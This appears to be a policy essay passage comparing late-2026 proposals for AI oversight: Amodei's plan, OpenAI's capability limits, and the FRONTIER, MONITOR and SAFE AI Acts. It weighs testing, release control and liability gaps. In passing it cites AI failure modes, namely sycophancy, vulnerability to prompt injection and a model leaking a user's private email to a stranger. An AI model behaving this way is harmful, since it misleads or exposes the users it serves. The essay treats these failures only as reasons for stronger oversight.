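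On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals. By the end of that week, Congress had three serious bills before it, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills. The last column of the table lists the largest gap in each proposal, based on summaries by supporters or reporters.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop one | Largest gap |
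|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, with evaluators inside companies | The government | No named person answers for accepting a defect |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Neither principle says | Neither principle says | Defects that have little to do with capability |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | The government | No binding federal safety standards |
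| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The government, by refusing approval | Possibly, use inside the company before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Most measures start after 18 months |

Amodei's plan covers more of the five practices than OpenAI's does. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Outside evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to safety work, so warnings could reach people outside the company. But unless the government used its power to block releases, the evaluators could still end up like DOT&E, with excellent information and no say over the release. Amodei's speed limits address a different danger, that AI will improve faster than safety research, and would not have stopped the Patriot office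 from underestimating a clock error.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, quotes its two principles in a piece with the same title: the limits would evolve, and passing each threshold would require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place." He calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a required demonstration can be a real limit. California required one before Waymo's cars could return to freeways, and the requirement had force because the state set it and could refuse. OpenAI's principles do not identify anyone with that power. The measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. It would not detect sycophancy or vulnerability to prompt injection,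 and a model far below any capability limit can still send its user's private email to a stranger.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill with duties that varied by developer size, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version adds no binding federal standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had said that, at a minimum, the government should set the standards rather than companies. Without government standards, an auditor can report that a model failed a test, and the developer can reply that passing was never a condition of release. The Army had a similar defense for the Sergeant York gun, because reviewers reached different verdicts partly by judging it against different standards.

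Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It comes closest to making one identifiable official answer for the decision. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. But a check at release can come too late. The Army ordered 146 Sergeant York guns without reaching the full-rate decision that the testing law restricts. If MONITOR's approval applies only to public release, a company could use a defective model for months on its own research and systems.

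The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by having government evaluators test models before internal use and before release. Its sponsors also promise incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, who never agreed to the risk. Liability gives a company a reason to repair a defect instead of relying on a workaround, and lawsuits could reveal training decisions that a company's own inquiry might skip. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, this liability would not cover harm to the model's own users, such as people a sycophantic model encouraged to act on impulse.

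None of these summaries mentions an expiry date for restrictions or a requirement that inquiries examine design. Both would be easy to add. A regulator that can block a model could also approve it for limited use until a set date, and incident reports could be required to state which training or design decisions contributed to the incident.

The 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect is harder to accept. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, and at that pace it would release about seven more during the delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but those suit a crisis better than an ordinary defect. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, but hiring an auditor does not by itself oblige a company to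 act on the findings.
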